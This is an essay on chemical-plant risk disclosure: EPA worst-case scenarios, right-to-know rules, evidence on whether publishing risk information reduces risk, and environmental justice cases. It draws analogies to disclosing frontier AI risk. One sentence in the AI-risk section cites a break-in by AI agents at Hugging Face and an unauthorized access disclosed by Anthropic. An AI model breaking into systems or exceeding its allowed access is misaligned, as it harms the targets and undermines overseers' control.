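Many waterworks disinfect drinking water with chlorine, which they often buy in one-ton containers. A small waterworks that connects two of these to its equipment has 4,000 pounds of chlorine in the process. That is above the threshold of 2,500 pounds, so the waterworks needs a risk management plan.

EPA's technical guidance sets out the calculation. The worst-case scenario uses the largest single vessel, so the company assumes that it loses one container of 2,000 pounds. For a gas, it must assume that everything escapes in ten minutes:

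2,000 ÷ 10 = 200 pounds per minute.

The assumed weather is also standard, with a wind of 1.5 metres per second, about walking pace, and very stable air, as on a clear, calm night. In these conditions, a gas cloud drifts slowly and stays concentrated.

The company next needs to know the concentration at which chlorine is dangerous, which EPA set at about three parts per million. Nearly everyone could breathe that much for an hour without irreversible harm or becoming unable to escape. In EPA's table for chlorine, a release of 200 pounds per minute stays above this limit for 3.0 miles over open country and 1.3 miles in a town, where buildings break up the cloud.

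The company draws a circle of that radius around the container and uses census data to count the residents inside. If the waterworks is in a town with 5,000 people per square mile, the result is

π × 1.3² × 5,000 ≈ 27,000 people.

In open country with 500 people per square mile, the circle would be larger but contain only about 14,000 people. The company must also record whether schools, hospitals, prisons or parks are inside the circle.

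These figures count everyone in the circle, which covers everywhere the cloud could reach because nobody knows which way the wind will be blowing. They are not predictions of how many people would die. The wind can blow the cloud in only one direction at a time, so most of the 27,000 would be outside it, and many of those inside it would recover.

### Consequences without a probability

The waterworks does not have to estimate how likely its worst-case scenario is, so two waterworks with the same containers and the same number of neighbours report the same figures, even if one is well maintained and the other has rusty valves. A company may count passive barriers, such as a wall around a tank, but not alarms, sprinklers or anything else that needs power or a person to work it. To shrink its circle, it usually has to store less of the chemical, use smaller vessels or switch to something safer,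 such as bleach.

Leaving out probability has advantages. Companies and their critics could argue for years about the chance of an accident that has never happened at a particular plant, and a company would be tempted to choose a low number. The size of a container is much harder to dispute. Residents can compare one plant with another, and the fire service can see how large an area it might have to evacuate. The same approach might suit other dangers whose probability nobody can calculate, including those from AI.

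But a family deciding whether to buy a house near the waterworks would like to know the odds of the worst case, and the plan would be the same whether they were one in 1,000 each year or one in a million. Over thirty years, the first comes to about 3%, and the family might reasonably look elsewhere, while the second comes to about one in 33,000, which most people would ignore.

The accident history only partly makes up for this. If a plant has a 1% chance of a disaster each year, its chance of getting through five years without one is 0.99<sup>5</sup>, or about 95%, so a clean five-year record is weak evidence that a disaster is unlikely. Combined records from all the plants are more informative, but mostly about smaller accidents. Since 2004, companies have reported more than 2,800 incidents at plants in the programme, with 113 deaths and about 764,000 people evacuated or told to shelter,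 according to Earthjustice's *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*. That is about one death for every 25 incidents, so a typical accident is far less severe than the worst case.

### The 1999 act and the reading rooms

In the late 1990s the EPA planned to put the risk management plans on the internet, including the worst-case scenarios. The FBI and the chemical industry objected that terrorists could use them to find the plants where an attack would endanger the most people.

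In August 1999 Congress passed the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act. It temporarily exempted the worst-case and alternative scenarios from freedom-of-information requests. It also required the government to assess the danger of publishing them online and the benefits of openness, then write permanent rules.

In more than 7,000 of the worst-case scenarios for toxic chemicals, almost half of the total, over 1,000 people lived within the danger distance. In an assessment dated April 18, 2000, the Justice Department concluded that collecting scattered public information in one place would help criminals choose targets. An EPA assessment dated the same day concluded that publishing the scenarios would probably make accidents fewer and less severe by pressing companies to improve.

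The government compromised by putting paper copies in federal reading rooms. Visitors can take notes but cannot copy the pages. They can look up any plant whose danger zone extends into the district where they live or work and, according to EPA, up to ten other plants a year. The agency admits that even large states have few reading rooms and that these are generally far from the people at risk. Someone who lives near a waterworks may have to drive for hours to read a number that the company could have mailed to them.

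Companies are free to publish their own scenarios. EPA also runs the Vulnerable Zone Indicator System, which lets people check whether an address may be in a plant's danger zone but does not name the plant.

The 1999 act did not restrict the rest of the plan, such as the accident history, but EPA took that offline too after the attacks of September 11, 2001. For over twenty years, people generally had to request it or go to a reading room.

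### The 2024 rule and the proposal to replace it

EPA has changed its position on openness under almost every new president. In January 2017, in the last days of the Obama administration, it issued a rule requiring plants to give information about their chemicals within 45 days to anyone who asked. Most of that rule never took effect. EPA repealed the requirement in 2019, under President Trump, because it thought it had given too little weight to security, but it still required plants to hold a public meeting after certain accidents.

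Under President Biden, EPA brought the requirement back in 2024 in a narrower form. People could request information only if they lived, worked or spent significant time within six miles of the plant. EPA chose six miles because 90% of the worst-case distances for toxic chemicals are no longer than that. Where the distance is longer, some people inside the danger zone would have no right to ask. The rule also required plants to tell residents that the information existed and to provide it in more than one language.

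EPA also launched the Public Data Tool, a website where anyone could find plants on a map and read most of their plans. The website left out the worst-case and alternative scenarios, which the 1999 act still restricts. People could therefore learn on the website which chemicals a plant held, what accidents had happened there and how the plant would respond to another, but not how far a release could travel.

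Trade associations for the chemical and oil industries petitioned EPA to reconsider the 2024 rule, and the agency refused in December of that year, according to EPA's *Risk Management Program Safer Communities by Chemical Accident Prevention Final Rule*. In January 2025 a coalition of industry groups asked EPA to shut down the data tool immediately on security grounds. Under the next administration, EPA announced in March that it was reconsidering the whole rule, and it removed the tool in April.

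On February 24, 2026, EPA proposed a replacement under which plants would no longer have to answer residents' requests. EPA would instead put the tool back online and commit to publishing each plant's chemicals, safety data sheets, accident history, emergency contacts and scheduled exercises. The map would not return, and people could search only by county or plant name. EPA would also drop the requirement to translate the information, partly because President Trump had designated English as the official language.

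EPA reasoned that a single website would treat all plants alike, would not depend on a company's willingness to reply, and would help people whose local committee had stopped working. It estimated that companies would save $12.8 million a year on sharing information, and it thought criminals would find it harder to compare targets without a map.

Some of these reasons are good. A resident who looks up a plant online does not have to wait 45 days or tell the company that she is asking. The proposal would give people more information than they have had since April 2025, but less help in finding it than the 2024 rule.

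The security argument is weaker, and much of the evidence against it comes from EPA. The agency wrote that it knew of no new data linking the publication of sensitive information to crime or deliberate releases. It also cited a study that found no terrorist attack on a North American chemical plant or similar site since the 1970s. This record doesn't prove that publishing everything would be safe, because the government has never made the worst-case scenarios freely available online, so nobody knows what terrorists would have done with them.

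*Proposed Rule Doesn't Consider the Latest Research, Threats to Communities* (Chernila and Pacenza, 2026) is the fullest objection to the information changes.

The Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, a network of researchers and nonprofit staff who track what the government publishes, pointed out that sharing information would cost each of the 11,510 plants an average of only about $1,112 a year, and that some of the owners earn billions. It also objected that EPA was asking people to comment on changes to a website the agency had already taken down.

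They argue that if a release would be catastrophic enough to attract terrorists, it would be catastrophic enough for the neighbours to know about. But EPA could accept that the neighbours have a strong interest in knowing and still think that attackers would gain more from the same information. It is better to ask whom each restriction hinders. Removing the map could hinder residents more than attackers. An attacker who has chosen a plant can still search for it by name, but a resident who has never heard of it cannot, and if she lives near a county line, a search of her own county may miss the nearest plant.

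Chernila and Pacenza also cite a March 2026 explosion at a Valero refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, when the refinery's plan was no longer online. They don't show that anyone was hurt because the plan was offline, and local officials can get plans in other ways. The case is better evidence that residents had lost a quick way to look up the danger than that this loss made the accident worse.

The two sides also disagree about whether plants are already safe enough. Information accounts for only about a twentieth of the proposal's savings. Most of the rest would come from no longer requiring some refineries and chemical plants to adopt safer technology. In defence of this, EPA noted that accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. Chernila and Pacenza replied with a campaign group's count of 213 dangerous chemical incidents in 2025, but only 66 of those were at plants in the programme, so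 the count is weak evidence against EPA's claim. *Chemical Accidents Are on the Rise as Trump Proposes Weakening Regulations* (Gross, 2026) reported that releases that hurt or killed people had risen by nearly 50% in recent years.

EPA had not made the proposal final by late September 2026, when Earthjustice, which opposes it, was still urging the agency to change course. EPA received about 31,000 comments before the comment period closed in May, and lawyers expected a final rule late in the year, according to Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026). A final rule may not settle the matter. Companies, states or environmental groups have challenged each earlier version in court, and most of those cases are still pending but dormant, according to Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026).

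Until EPA finishes, the 2024 rule remains law, but plants do not have to start answering residents' requests until May 2027.

### Europe's Seveso rules

European countries put less of the burden on residents. Their rules are named after Seveso, an Italian town where a chemical plant released a cloud containing dioxin, a very toxic compound, in July 1976. The European Community adopted its first directive on such accidents in 1982. Italy applied the directive through the decree that officials in Manfredonia failed to carry out.

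The current version, from 2012, divides sites into two tiers according to how much of a dangerous substance they hold. For both tiers, the public must always be able to find out, including online, what the site does, what its main hazards are and how people will be warned. For the upper tier, everyone likely to be affected by a major accident, as well as schools and hospitals, must also receive clear information about safety measures and what to do, without having to request it. The information must be sent at least every five years, and it often comes as a leaflet through the door.

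The company that runs an upper-tier site must also write a safety report describing possible major accidents and their probability or the conditions in which they could occur. Residents can ask to see the report, although the authorities may remove confidential parts. If an accident could affect another member state, the government must give that state enough information to prepare.

The European leaflet does not have to include the main figures in an American plan, which are the worst-case distance and the number of people living within it. A family near a European waterworks may know to close the windows and turn on the radio when the siren sounds, but not how far the chlorine could travel. An American family can find out the distance if they know the plan exists and can get to a reading room, but they may never have been told to close the windows.

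## Whether publishing risk information reduces risk

A leaflet that tells people to close their windows may save a family during a chlorine leak, but it doesn't prevent the leak. Supporters of right-to-know laws often go further and claim that publishing information about a danger reduces the danger. If they are right, people who cannot refuse a risk have a reason to want information about it published even if they never read it.

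A firm's published risk information makes its factory safer only if somebody reads it, that reader can penalize the firm in some way, and the firm responds by reducing the danger itself.

### The action cycle

Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, call this process an action cycle and divide it into six steps:

1. A government requires disclosure.
2. A firm publishes new information.
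3. Users notice the information and work out what it means for them.
4. Users act on it.
5. The firm notices what users did and works out what it means for the firm.
6. The firm responds.

They distinguish a rule that changes what people do from one that achieves its purpose. A shopper who reads a nutrition label and picks biscuits low in calories but high in saturated fat has responded to the label, but she has not lowered her risk of heart disease, which the law was meant to do.

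The cycle can break at any step. Most patients ignore hospital report cards and ask their doctor or family instead, so the information never gets past step 3. Labels on hazardous substances at work had little impact, partly because workers had few other jobs to go to and little power to change their working conditions. Most people at risk from frontier AI are in a similar position.

Firms can also respond before risk information is published. American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the government first published their figures. A researcher who looks only for changes after publication would miss this early response.

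### Share prices and the first toxic release figures

The best-known test of the action cycle came in June 1989, when EPA released the first figures from the Toxics Release Inventory. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that journalists were more likely to write about a firm's releases if its figures were high. Firms in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value on the day the figures were released.

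Researchers get such numbers from event studies. They use earlier trading to estimate how a firm's shares normally move with the market, and then compare the day's actual return with the one they would have predicted:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return).

Here β measures how strongly the shares follow the market, and α is their usual return when the market is flat. If α is 0 and β is 1.2, the shares should fall 1.2% on a day when the market falls 1%. If they fall 2%, the abnormal return is −0.8%.

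Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information As Regulation*, found that the firms whose share prices fell most on the day of publication later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. This fits the whole action cycle, with investors as the readers. But the firms that surprised investors most may also have had the most waste they could cut cheaply, and regulators and local campaigners may have singled them out. The study therefore doesn't establish that the falls in share prices caused the cuts.

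Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, also found a statistical problem. Event studies usually treat each firm as separate evidence, but EPA published every firm's figures on the same day, so other news that day could have moved all the shares at once. Suppose 100 firms' shares each vary by 2% a day. If they vary independently, their average varies by only 0.2%, and a fall of 0.5% would be hard to attribute to chance. If the correlation between any two is just 0.1, the average varies by about 0.66%, and the same fall could easily be due to chance.

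When Bui corrected for this, she found almost no significant abnormal returns among oil companies. She tested only one industry, so her result weakens Hamilton's but doesn't refute it.

Investors may also be reacting to the fines and clean-up costs they expect rather than to the pollution itself. *News Media as a Channel of Environmental Information Disclosure* reports that negative environmental news lowered firms' market value by an average of 1.2%. But Cohen's (2001) review of the field, *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment*, noted that several studies attributed such falls entirely to those expected costs. If those studies are right, investors mainly punish polluters that the law would have punished anyway.

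### Why reported emissions fell

Reported toxic releases in the United States fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994, and many people credited the Toxics Release Inventory. But nobody had tracked these emissions nationally before 1987, so researchers cannot tell whether they were already falling. The reported decline could also have come from new technology, a recession, another law or a change in how firms counted their releases.

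Some of the reported decline did not reflect less pollution. Fung and colleagues report that some firms changed their definitions or their methods of estimating releases, and that others may have switched to unlisted and perhaps more toxic chemicals. A plant that reports 100 tonnes one year and 60 the next, after adopting a new estimation formula, may be releasing the same amount as before. Cohen pointed out that a company could also drop from the top of the list of polluters by turning a dirty part of its business into a separate supplier. Firms report their own figures, and the government's quality surveys covered only about 50 plants at a time.

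Bui studied refineries because they have little scope to replace listed chemicals with unlisted ones. Their toxic air emissions fell by about 40% between 1988 and 1995, even though their output rose. This looks like a real improvement, although their much smaller releases to water rose by more than half. Refineries that spent more on controlling ordinary air pollution, which other rules already limited, also released fewer toxic chemicals, so Bui concluded that much of the improvement was a by-product of those rules.

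She still thought the inventory might have worked, most likely by giving state and local governments data they could use to set stricter rules. Refineries were cleaner in states that had set their own targets for reducing toxic releases, but those states may differ in other ways, so this comparison isn't conclusive either.

### Violations by water suppliers

A change in American drinking-water law allowed a better test. Since 1998, water suppliers have had to produce an annual report for customers that lists any violations of drinking-water standards. Suppliers with up to 500 customers only have to provide it on request. Those with 501 to 9,999 must publish it, for instance in a local newspaper, and those with at least 10,000 had to mail it to every customer.

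Researchers can compare suppliers that faced different requirements at the same time, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose large suppliers face an extra requirement, and their average violations fall from 10 to 5 while small suppliers' fall from 10 to 8. Researchers would estimate that large suppliers' violations would have fallen by 2 anyway and attribute the remaining fall of 3 to the extra requirement. This works only if both groups would have followed the same trend without it.

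Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 water suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that having to mail the reports led larger utilities to reduce their total violations by 30% to 44%. Severe health violations fell by 40% to 57%, according to the Transparency Policy Project.

Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, repeated the test with national data on more than 46,000 suppliers. Violations of health standards fell by about 33%, and the improvement lasted at least the four years they could observe. They found no evidence that suppliers had reduced bacteria by adding more disinfectant, which can create chemicals that may cause cancer.

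It made little reliable difference whether suppliers mailed the report or only published it. The response also did not depend on customers' politics or demographics. Customers could hardly switch suppliers, because nearly all the suppliers are local monopolies. Baker and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that suppliers learned about their own failings by compiling the reports. If so, the suppliers went straight from step 2 of the action cycle to step 6 without needing an outside reader. The researchers could not test this because they had no data on what happened inside the suppliers.

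They also had to rely on recorded violations. Government auditors estimated that states correctly passed on 76% of health violations to EPA, but only about 16% of monitoring violations. Earlier research had found suppliers sampling their water in ways that helped them avoid violations. If the new reports encouraged more of this, some of the 33% would be violations that nobody recorded.

### Injuries in mines

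The clearest evidence that it matters who reads risk information comes from American mines. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required public companies to report their mines' injuries and safety citations in their financial filings, although this information was already publicly available on the mine safety regulator's website.

Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* summarises a study by Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and Mark Maffett, who compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners did not have to file. The new requirement reduced safety citations by about 11% and injuries by 13%. It also reduced productivity by 0.9%, which suggests that the mines changed how they worked, because managers who were only hiding injuries would have had no reason to dig less.

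A company had to file a report immediately if an inspector found an imminent danger. Mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much after such a filing as when the inspector's order appeared only on the regulator's website. Investors apparently responded because information that was already public now appeared where they were already looking.

Public companies may have been improving faster than private ones for other reasons, though the sharper reaction to the filings makes it less likely that those reasons explain the whole difference. The study measured ordinary injuries and citations, so it doesn't show whether the filings made a major mine explosion less likely.

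### House prices near plants

If people who live near a plant learn that it is more dangerous than they thought, houses there should become cheaper. Bui and Mayer compared repeated sales of the same houses in Massachusetts and found that reported toxic releases had no significant effect on prices within a ZIP code. Residents may have ignored the reports or already guessed what they contained. A ZIP code may also be too large to reveal a price drop on the few streets closest to a plant.

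Later research found more of a reaction. EPA extended the inventory to more heavily polluting industries in 1998 and published their first figures in 2000, according to Moulton, Sanders and Wentland. Sanders found that the additional data led households to revise their beliefs about local pollution. *The Impact of Carcinogenic Risk Exposure on Housing Values* looks at plants that had emitted a chemical before the authorities reclassified its cancer risk. Houses within three miles lost 1% to 2% of their value compared with houses farther away, and the loss was greater where the media presence was stronger.

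The losses are larger after accidents. In *The External Costs of Industrial Chemical Accidents*, Guignet, Jenkins and colleagues used home sales across the United States to estimate that an accident that directly affected areas outside the site lowered home values within 5.75 kilometres by 2% to 3%. The average home lost $5,350, and the effect lasted at least 15 years. If buyers had fully understood the danger beforehand, the accident should have lowered prices less.

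None of this makes plants safer by itself, because homeowners bear the cost. Bui suggests that lower prices nearby could benefit a polluting plant, for example by making land for expansion cheaper. Falling house prices show that people received the information, but a plant has a reason to respond only if homeowners sue it, complain to officials or find some other way to pass on their loss.

### The case that mandated disclosure mostly fails

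The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think researchers have been looking at exceptions to the general failure of disclosure. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), they found several hundred statutes in three American states that require people, from mortgage lenders to dog breeders, to disclose information. They reviewed studies of loan terms, medical consent forms and standard contracts, and concluded that the disclosures generally failed to improve people's decisions. Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote in *More Than You Wanted to Know* that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

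They argue that failure is inherent in disclosure because legislators have to choose the right information, firms have to assemble and present it properly, and people have to read it, understand it and use it well. If each of the action cycle's six steps had an independent 80% chance of success, all six would succeed only about a quarter of the time. They also think legislators choose disclosure because it is politically easy, and so neglect better kinds of regulation.

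Eric Orts, a professor at the Wharton School, replied in The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* that they had overlooked many cases in which disclosure seems to work, such as greenhouse gas reporting and energy labels. He also suggested that having to report can make a firm examine itself. He gave little evidence for his examples, but the drinking water results support his point about self-examination. They also show that disclosure can succeed even when the public does not complete every step.

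The critique is mainly about standard forms given to someone who is about to make a choice, such as a borrower or a patient. It is a strong reason not to expect much from a leaflet on AI risk sent to every household, since the recipients would have even fewer options than a borrower does. It applies less to figures published for regulators or fund managers, who read such material as part of their job. But the point that disclosure can displace better regulation still applies, because a legislature that makes AI developers publish safety documents may believe it has dealt with the danger.

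### Tests on rare harms

Most of this evidence concerns frequent events. Factories release chemicals every day, and tens of thousands of water suppliers can each break a rule several times a year, so researchers have many cases to count. Disasters are much harder to study, as a dispute over restaurants in Los Angeles shows.

In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in their windows. Five years later, the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that the grades had reduced hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%. Fung and colleagues cited the result as a leading example of effective disclosure, and nearly 30 places around the world adopted restaurant grading after the study was published.

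Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from five years to 26. Southern California had suffered one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history before the grades were introduced, and admissions were falling as it ended. When the researchers applied the original method to other southern counties, which had not changed their grading rules, they found almost the same fall in admissions. Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions in Los Angeles had still fallen compared with central and northern California, but conceded that the difference from the rest of southern California was not significant.

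A few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions. Ho and colleagues explain that researchers who study only a few years can therefore mistake the end of an outbreak for the success of a policy. Better designs avoid this error but cannot reliably detect even a large improvement. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine Jin and Leslie's other findings, that restaurants became cleaner and customers favoured higher grades. Disclosure may well have made kitchens cleaner, even if no one can show that it reduced illness.

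Serious chemical accidents are much rarer than food poisoning. Accidents at plants in EPA's Risk Management Program fell between 2014 and 2023, while the plants' risk management plans were offline. If EPA had put the plans online in 2014, supporters of disclosure would probably have credited it with the decline.

A fall in routine emissions is not good evidence that the risk of a disaster has fallen. A plant could reduce its reported releases by capturing a gas it used to vent and storing it in a large tank. Its annual figures would improve even though its worst possible accident would be more severe.

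With frontier AI, there are only a few companies to observe. Suppose that five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster in any year, and that a disclosure law would halve it. The chance of five years without a disaster is

0.98<sup>25</sup> ≈ 60% without the law's benefit, and 0.99<sup>25</sup> ≈ 78% with it.

Someone who started out 50% confident that the law worked should be only about 56% confident after five years without a disaster. If a disaster did happen, it might be too late to improve the law.

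### Which links exist for catastrophic AI risk

Cohen warned against assuming that a successful disclosure programme will work elsewhere without knowing why it worked. Disclosure about catastrophic AI risk may fail mainly for lack of readers able and willing to penalise the developer. Most people at risk buy nothing from the developer and own no share of it. Customers can leave, but each gets the full benefit of a more capable model and bears only a tiny part of the danger.

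Informing investors worked for mines, but investors care about harms that cost the company money. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) matched AI incidents to companies' financial filings and found that half of the incidents involved a kind of risk the company had never disclosed. It also cites research in which share prices reacted less to an AI incident if the company had disclosed the risk beforehand, so disclosing a risk may even reduce the financial penalty for an incident. Investors also gain nothing by selling shares over a risk of human extinction, because extinction would make the cash worthless too.

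Publishing risk information could reduce risk by informing people with legal or political power. Bui's study suggests that officials may have been the most important readers of the toxic release figures. Similarly, a government that learned of a dangerous AI system could restrict it, and voters could press it to do so. But this would depend on regulation, so the information would achieve little if the government lacked suitable powers or did not want to use them.

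Readers also need comparable figures. Cohen reported that researchers found it nearly impossible to construct broad measures of environmental performance across industries, even though a pound of benzene is the same at every refinery. AI risk has no such common unit, and a developer may report that its model passed a test that a competitor never ran, or ran differently. The figures also need to be timely. EPA took up to 18 months to publish toxic release data, and with a similar delay, a developer could replace a model before its figures were published.

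Some AI risks allow good comparisons. Allmendinger and colleagues point to AI companies that narrowed the error gaps in their systems after an independent audit made those gaps public. Outsiders could measure the errors, and the companies could fix them and look better in the next test. Vague warnings do not allow this kind of comparison. In cybersecurity, companies' risk disclosures once helped to predict later breaches, but they became less predictive after official guidance in 2011 led companies to disclose the risk whether or not they were especially exposed.

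The last link is repeated feedback, which lets a water supplier that does badly one year improve before the next report. An extinction would leave nobody to learn from it. The nearest substitute is a record of smaller failures, such as the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face or the unauthorized access that Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus. These resemble the imminent dangers that mining companies have to report, but a government inspector identifies those dangers, while an AI developer often has to notice its own failures and decide whether they count.

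Fung and colleagues found that state rules for disclosing hospital medical errors had been ineffective, partly because few people are present when an error happens and experts may disagree about whether it was one. Likewise, a fall in reported AI incidents could mean either that systems had become safer or that developers were looking less carefully.

The experience of water suppliers is more encouraging, because it suggests that a company can learn from its own measurements even if no outsider acts on them. But a developer that already tests its models thoroughly would learn less this way, and one that expects to publish bad results has a reason to run fewer tests. Drinking-water law weakens that incentive by requiring suppliers to test at specified times and treating a missed test as a violation in itself.

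## Environmental justice: who is told and who is heard

A law that makes firms publish their hazards can reduce total pollution and still leave the worst of it beside the same homes. The environmental justice movement began with people living in such homes, who asked why the hazard was near them, who had decided to put it there, and why nobody had listened when they objected.

### The Warren County landfill and the first national study

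In the summer of 1978, the Ward Transformer Company paid truckers to dump liquid containing PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, along country roads in North Carolina at night. The dumping contaminated the soil along 240 miles of road in 14 counties, according to the North Carolina Department of Natural and Cultural Resources' *PCB Protests historical marker* (2023). The state needed somewhere to put the soil, so in December it bought land from a Warren County farmer who was short of money.

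The governor announced that the landfill would go in Afton, a rural community where 60% of the people were Black. Residents fought the plan for almost four years with lawsuits and scientific arguments. When the courts ruled against them, they tried to block the trucks. There were seven weeks of protests and more than 500 arrests in 1982, according to an online exhibition by UNC Libraries. The state still brought in more than 7,000 truckloads. According to The Exchange Project (2018) at the University of North Carolina, the state had chosen Afton even though the site did not fit EPA's guidelines, and did not finish decontaminating the soil for more than twenty years.

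The people of Afton knew about the state's plans for the landfill and explained what was wrong with them, but the state went ahead anyway.

After the protests, congressional auditors examined four landfills in the southeastern states and found that three of the surrounding communities were majority Black. Four landfills were too few to show a national pattern, so the United Church of Christ Commission for Racial Justice, a Protestant church's civil rights agency, commissioned the first national studies. It published them in *Toxic Wastes and Race in The United States* (1987). In the main study, researchers compared ZIP codes that had commercial hazardous waste facilities, which treat, store or bury other people's waste for a fee, with ZIP codes that had none.

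| Commercial facilities in the ZIP code | Average minority share of the population |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| One | 24% |
| Two or more, or one of the country's five largest landfills | 38% |

Race predicted the facilities' locations better than income or house prices did, even after the researchers allowed for region and how urban an area was. They put the odds that the pattern arose by chance at less than 1 in 10,000.

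The other study counted closed and abandoned toxic waste sites. Three out of five Black and Hispanic Americans lived in communities with at least one, but so did more than half of all Americans. The disparity was clearer in the cities with the most sites, where Black people were heavily over-represented. Memphis, Tennessee, had the most, with 173.

The commission urged the president to make federal agencies consider how their policies affected racial and ethnic communities. President Clinton issued such an order in February 1994. The order required each agency to identify and address disproportionate harm from its work to the health and environment of minority and low-income people, and it encouraged agencies to translate crucial documents where practical. But it gave nobody a right to sue. President Trump revoked it on January 21, 2025, in an order directed mainly at diversity programmes.

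### Distribution, participation and recognition

In October 1991, a summit in Washington that about 1,100 people attended adopted the 17 *Principles of Environmental Justice* (1991). Political theorists, David Schlosberg among them, have since sorted the movement's demands into three claims:

- **Distribution:** no group should bear much more than its share of the hazards, or get much less than its share of the benefits.
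- **Participation:** people at risk should have a fair part in the decision.
- **Recognition:** decision-makers should treat those people as equals whose language, knowledge and way of life count.

A decision can satisfy one of these and fail the others. A county that chose a landfill site by drawing lots among its valleys would give each valley the same chance of getting the landfill, but would give nobody a say. If it instead held a hearing where every resident could speak for three minutes, but ignored a farmer's warning about where the river floods because he was not an engineer, the farmer would have participated with little recognition.

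The delegates called for an end to the production of all toxins, so moving Afton's landfill to a rich white suburb would not have satisfied them. They also claimed a right to take part "as equal partners at every level of decision-making including needs assessment", the stage at which people ask whether a project is necessary at all. Sven Ove Hansson similarly complained that companies seeking consent offer the public a finished proposal. The principles also call for full compensation to victims and for informed consent, though the sentence on consent is about medical experiments on people of colour.

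### Which came first, the waste or the neighbours

The 1987 study looked at a single point in time, so it could not show how people and waste came to be in the same place. If a neighbourhood with an incinerator is 40% Black, it may already have been 40% Black when a company chose the site. Or it may have been 12% Black, and then the white residents who could afford to leave did so, rents fell, and poorer families moved in.

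Mohai and Saha (2015), in *Which came first, people or pollution?*, compared the people living near hazardous waste facilities before and after the facilities arrived. Their study covered 319 facilities across the United States, according to the University of Michigan's *Targeting minority, low-income neighborhoods for hazardous waste sites*. They concluded that racial discrimination and companies' habit of following the "path of least resistance" best explain today's disparities. Mohai added, in The University Record's *Minority, low-income neighborhoods targeted for hazardous waste*, that a neighbourhood whose population is already changing may attract facilities, rather than the facilities causing the change.

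Economists have found some evidence for the rival explanation. *Meeting Urban Housing Needs* points out that the usual methods cannot detect how individual households respond to pollution. Those methods use totals, and a group's total can stay the same while some members leave because of the fumes and others arrive for different reasons. Using a method designed to avoid this problem, the paper finds that white people in Los Angeles County were more likely than others to move away from polluting plants and less likely to move towards them. Over time, that would leave more minority residents, particularly Hispanic ones, living near the plants. But *Superfund taint and neighborhood change*, which follows seven of the country's most contaminated waste sites from 1970 to 2000, reports little evidence that any group was "coming to the nuisance".

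Each explanation can be true of different hazards. Mohai and Saha have the better evidence on waste facilities because their study covered the whole country and began before the facilities opened, but it does not settle the question for factories in Los Angeles.

The answer affects what information would help. If companies choose neighbourhoods that are unlikely to resist, residents need to hear about a project before anyone approves it. If poorer families move in later, they need to hear about the hazard before they sign a lease. People who move in have not necessarily freely accepted the risk. A family that rents beside a refinery because it can afford nothing else is much like Shrader-Frechette's workers, who took dangerous jobs because they had few alternatives.

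### The incinerator at Kettleman City

Kettleman City is a small, mostly Latino town in California's San Joaquin Valley. Around 1990, Chemical Waste Management wanted to add an incinerator to its toxic waste site four miles from homes. State law required the county to publish a report on the environmental effects and invite comments. The county did both in English, although almost 40% of the residents spoke only Spanish and repeatedly asked for a translation. The county's elected supervisors approved the incinerator.

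Residents sued, and a California Superior Court judge overturned the approval in *El Pueblo Para el Aire y Agua Limpio v. County of Kings* (1991). He found that the lack of a translation had "effectively precluded" residents' meaningful involvement. He thought it would have been enough for the county to translate an extended summary, the notices of meetings and the testimony at hearings.

The case is famous for the point about translation, but the judge's main complaint was that the county's analysis was wrong. In its report, the county had called the incinerator's contribution to air pollution insignificant because it would be only about 0.25% of the region's emissions. By that reasoning, 400 such incinerators could each be insignificant and together equal the region's entire emissions. The judge followed an earlier ruling that this method makes a new source look less important the worse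 the existing problem is. AI developers use similar reasoning when they argue that one more model adds little to a risk their competitors are creating anyway.

A careful reader could have caught another mistake in the report. Its study of effects on farmland assumed that the incinerator would emit 0.221 pounds of lead an hour, but other data put the figure at 0.44. A Spanish translation would have given residents both numbers, but few people without training would have noticed the discrepancy or known whether it mattered. Some local people did send the county better data on other sources of pollution, but the county did not seriously consider the data.

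A trial court's ruling does not bind other courts, but this one helped stop the project, and the company gave up the incinerator in 1993. Progress on providing information in Spanish was slower, and in 2016 the state was still promising it to the people of Kettleman City in the settlement of another dispute (YubaNet, 2016).

### Language, timing, technical help and answers

A firm can publish everything the law requires and still leave people with nothing they can use. In the simplest case, the report is in English and a family reads only Spanish. EPA's 2026 proposal to stop requiring chemical plants to translate their information would make such cases more common.

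Timing matters just as much. If a company releases an accurate report on the morning a plant opens, its neighbours can learn how to take shelter, but they can no longer argue for another site, a smaller plant or no plant.

People also need someone outside the company to check the document. An independent toxicologist would look for things like the two figures for lead at Kettleman City. Since the late 1980s, EPA has helped pay for such advice near the most contaminated American waste sites, with grants of up to $50,000 that let residents' groups hire their own technical adviser.

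Finally, people who object need an answer. An agency can transcribe a whole hearing and still issue the permit it had always intended to issue. The South Carolina Department of Environmental Services did better with an air permit for a computing centre in Spartanburg. Its *Response to Comments on Air Quality* contains eight pages of written responses to comments from the summer of 2025. Officials can write such a reply without agreeing with the objectors, but it lets the objectors see whether they were understood and lets a court examine the officials' reasons.

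### xAI's gas turbines in Memphis

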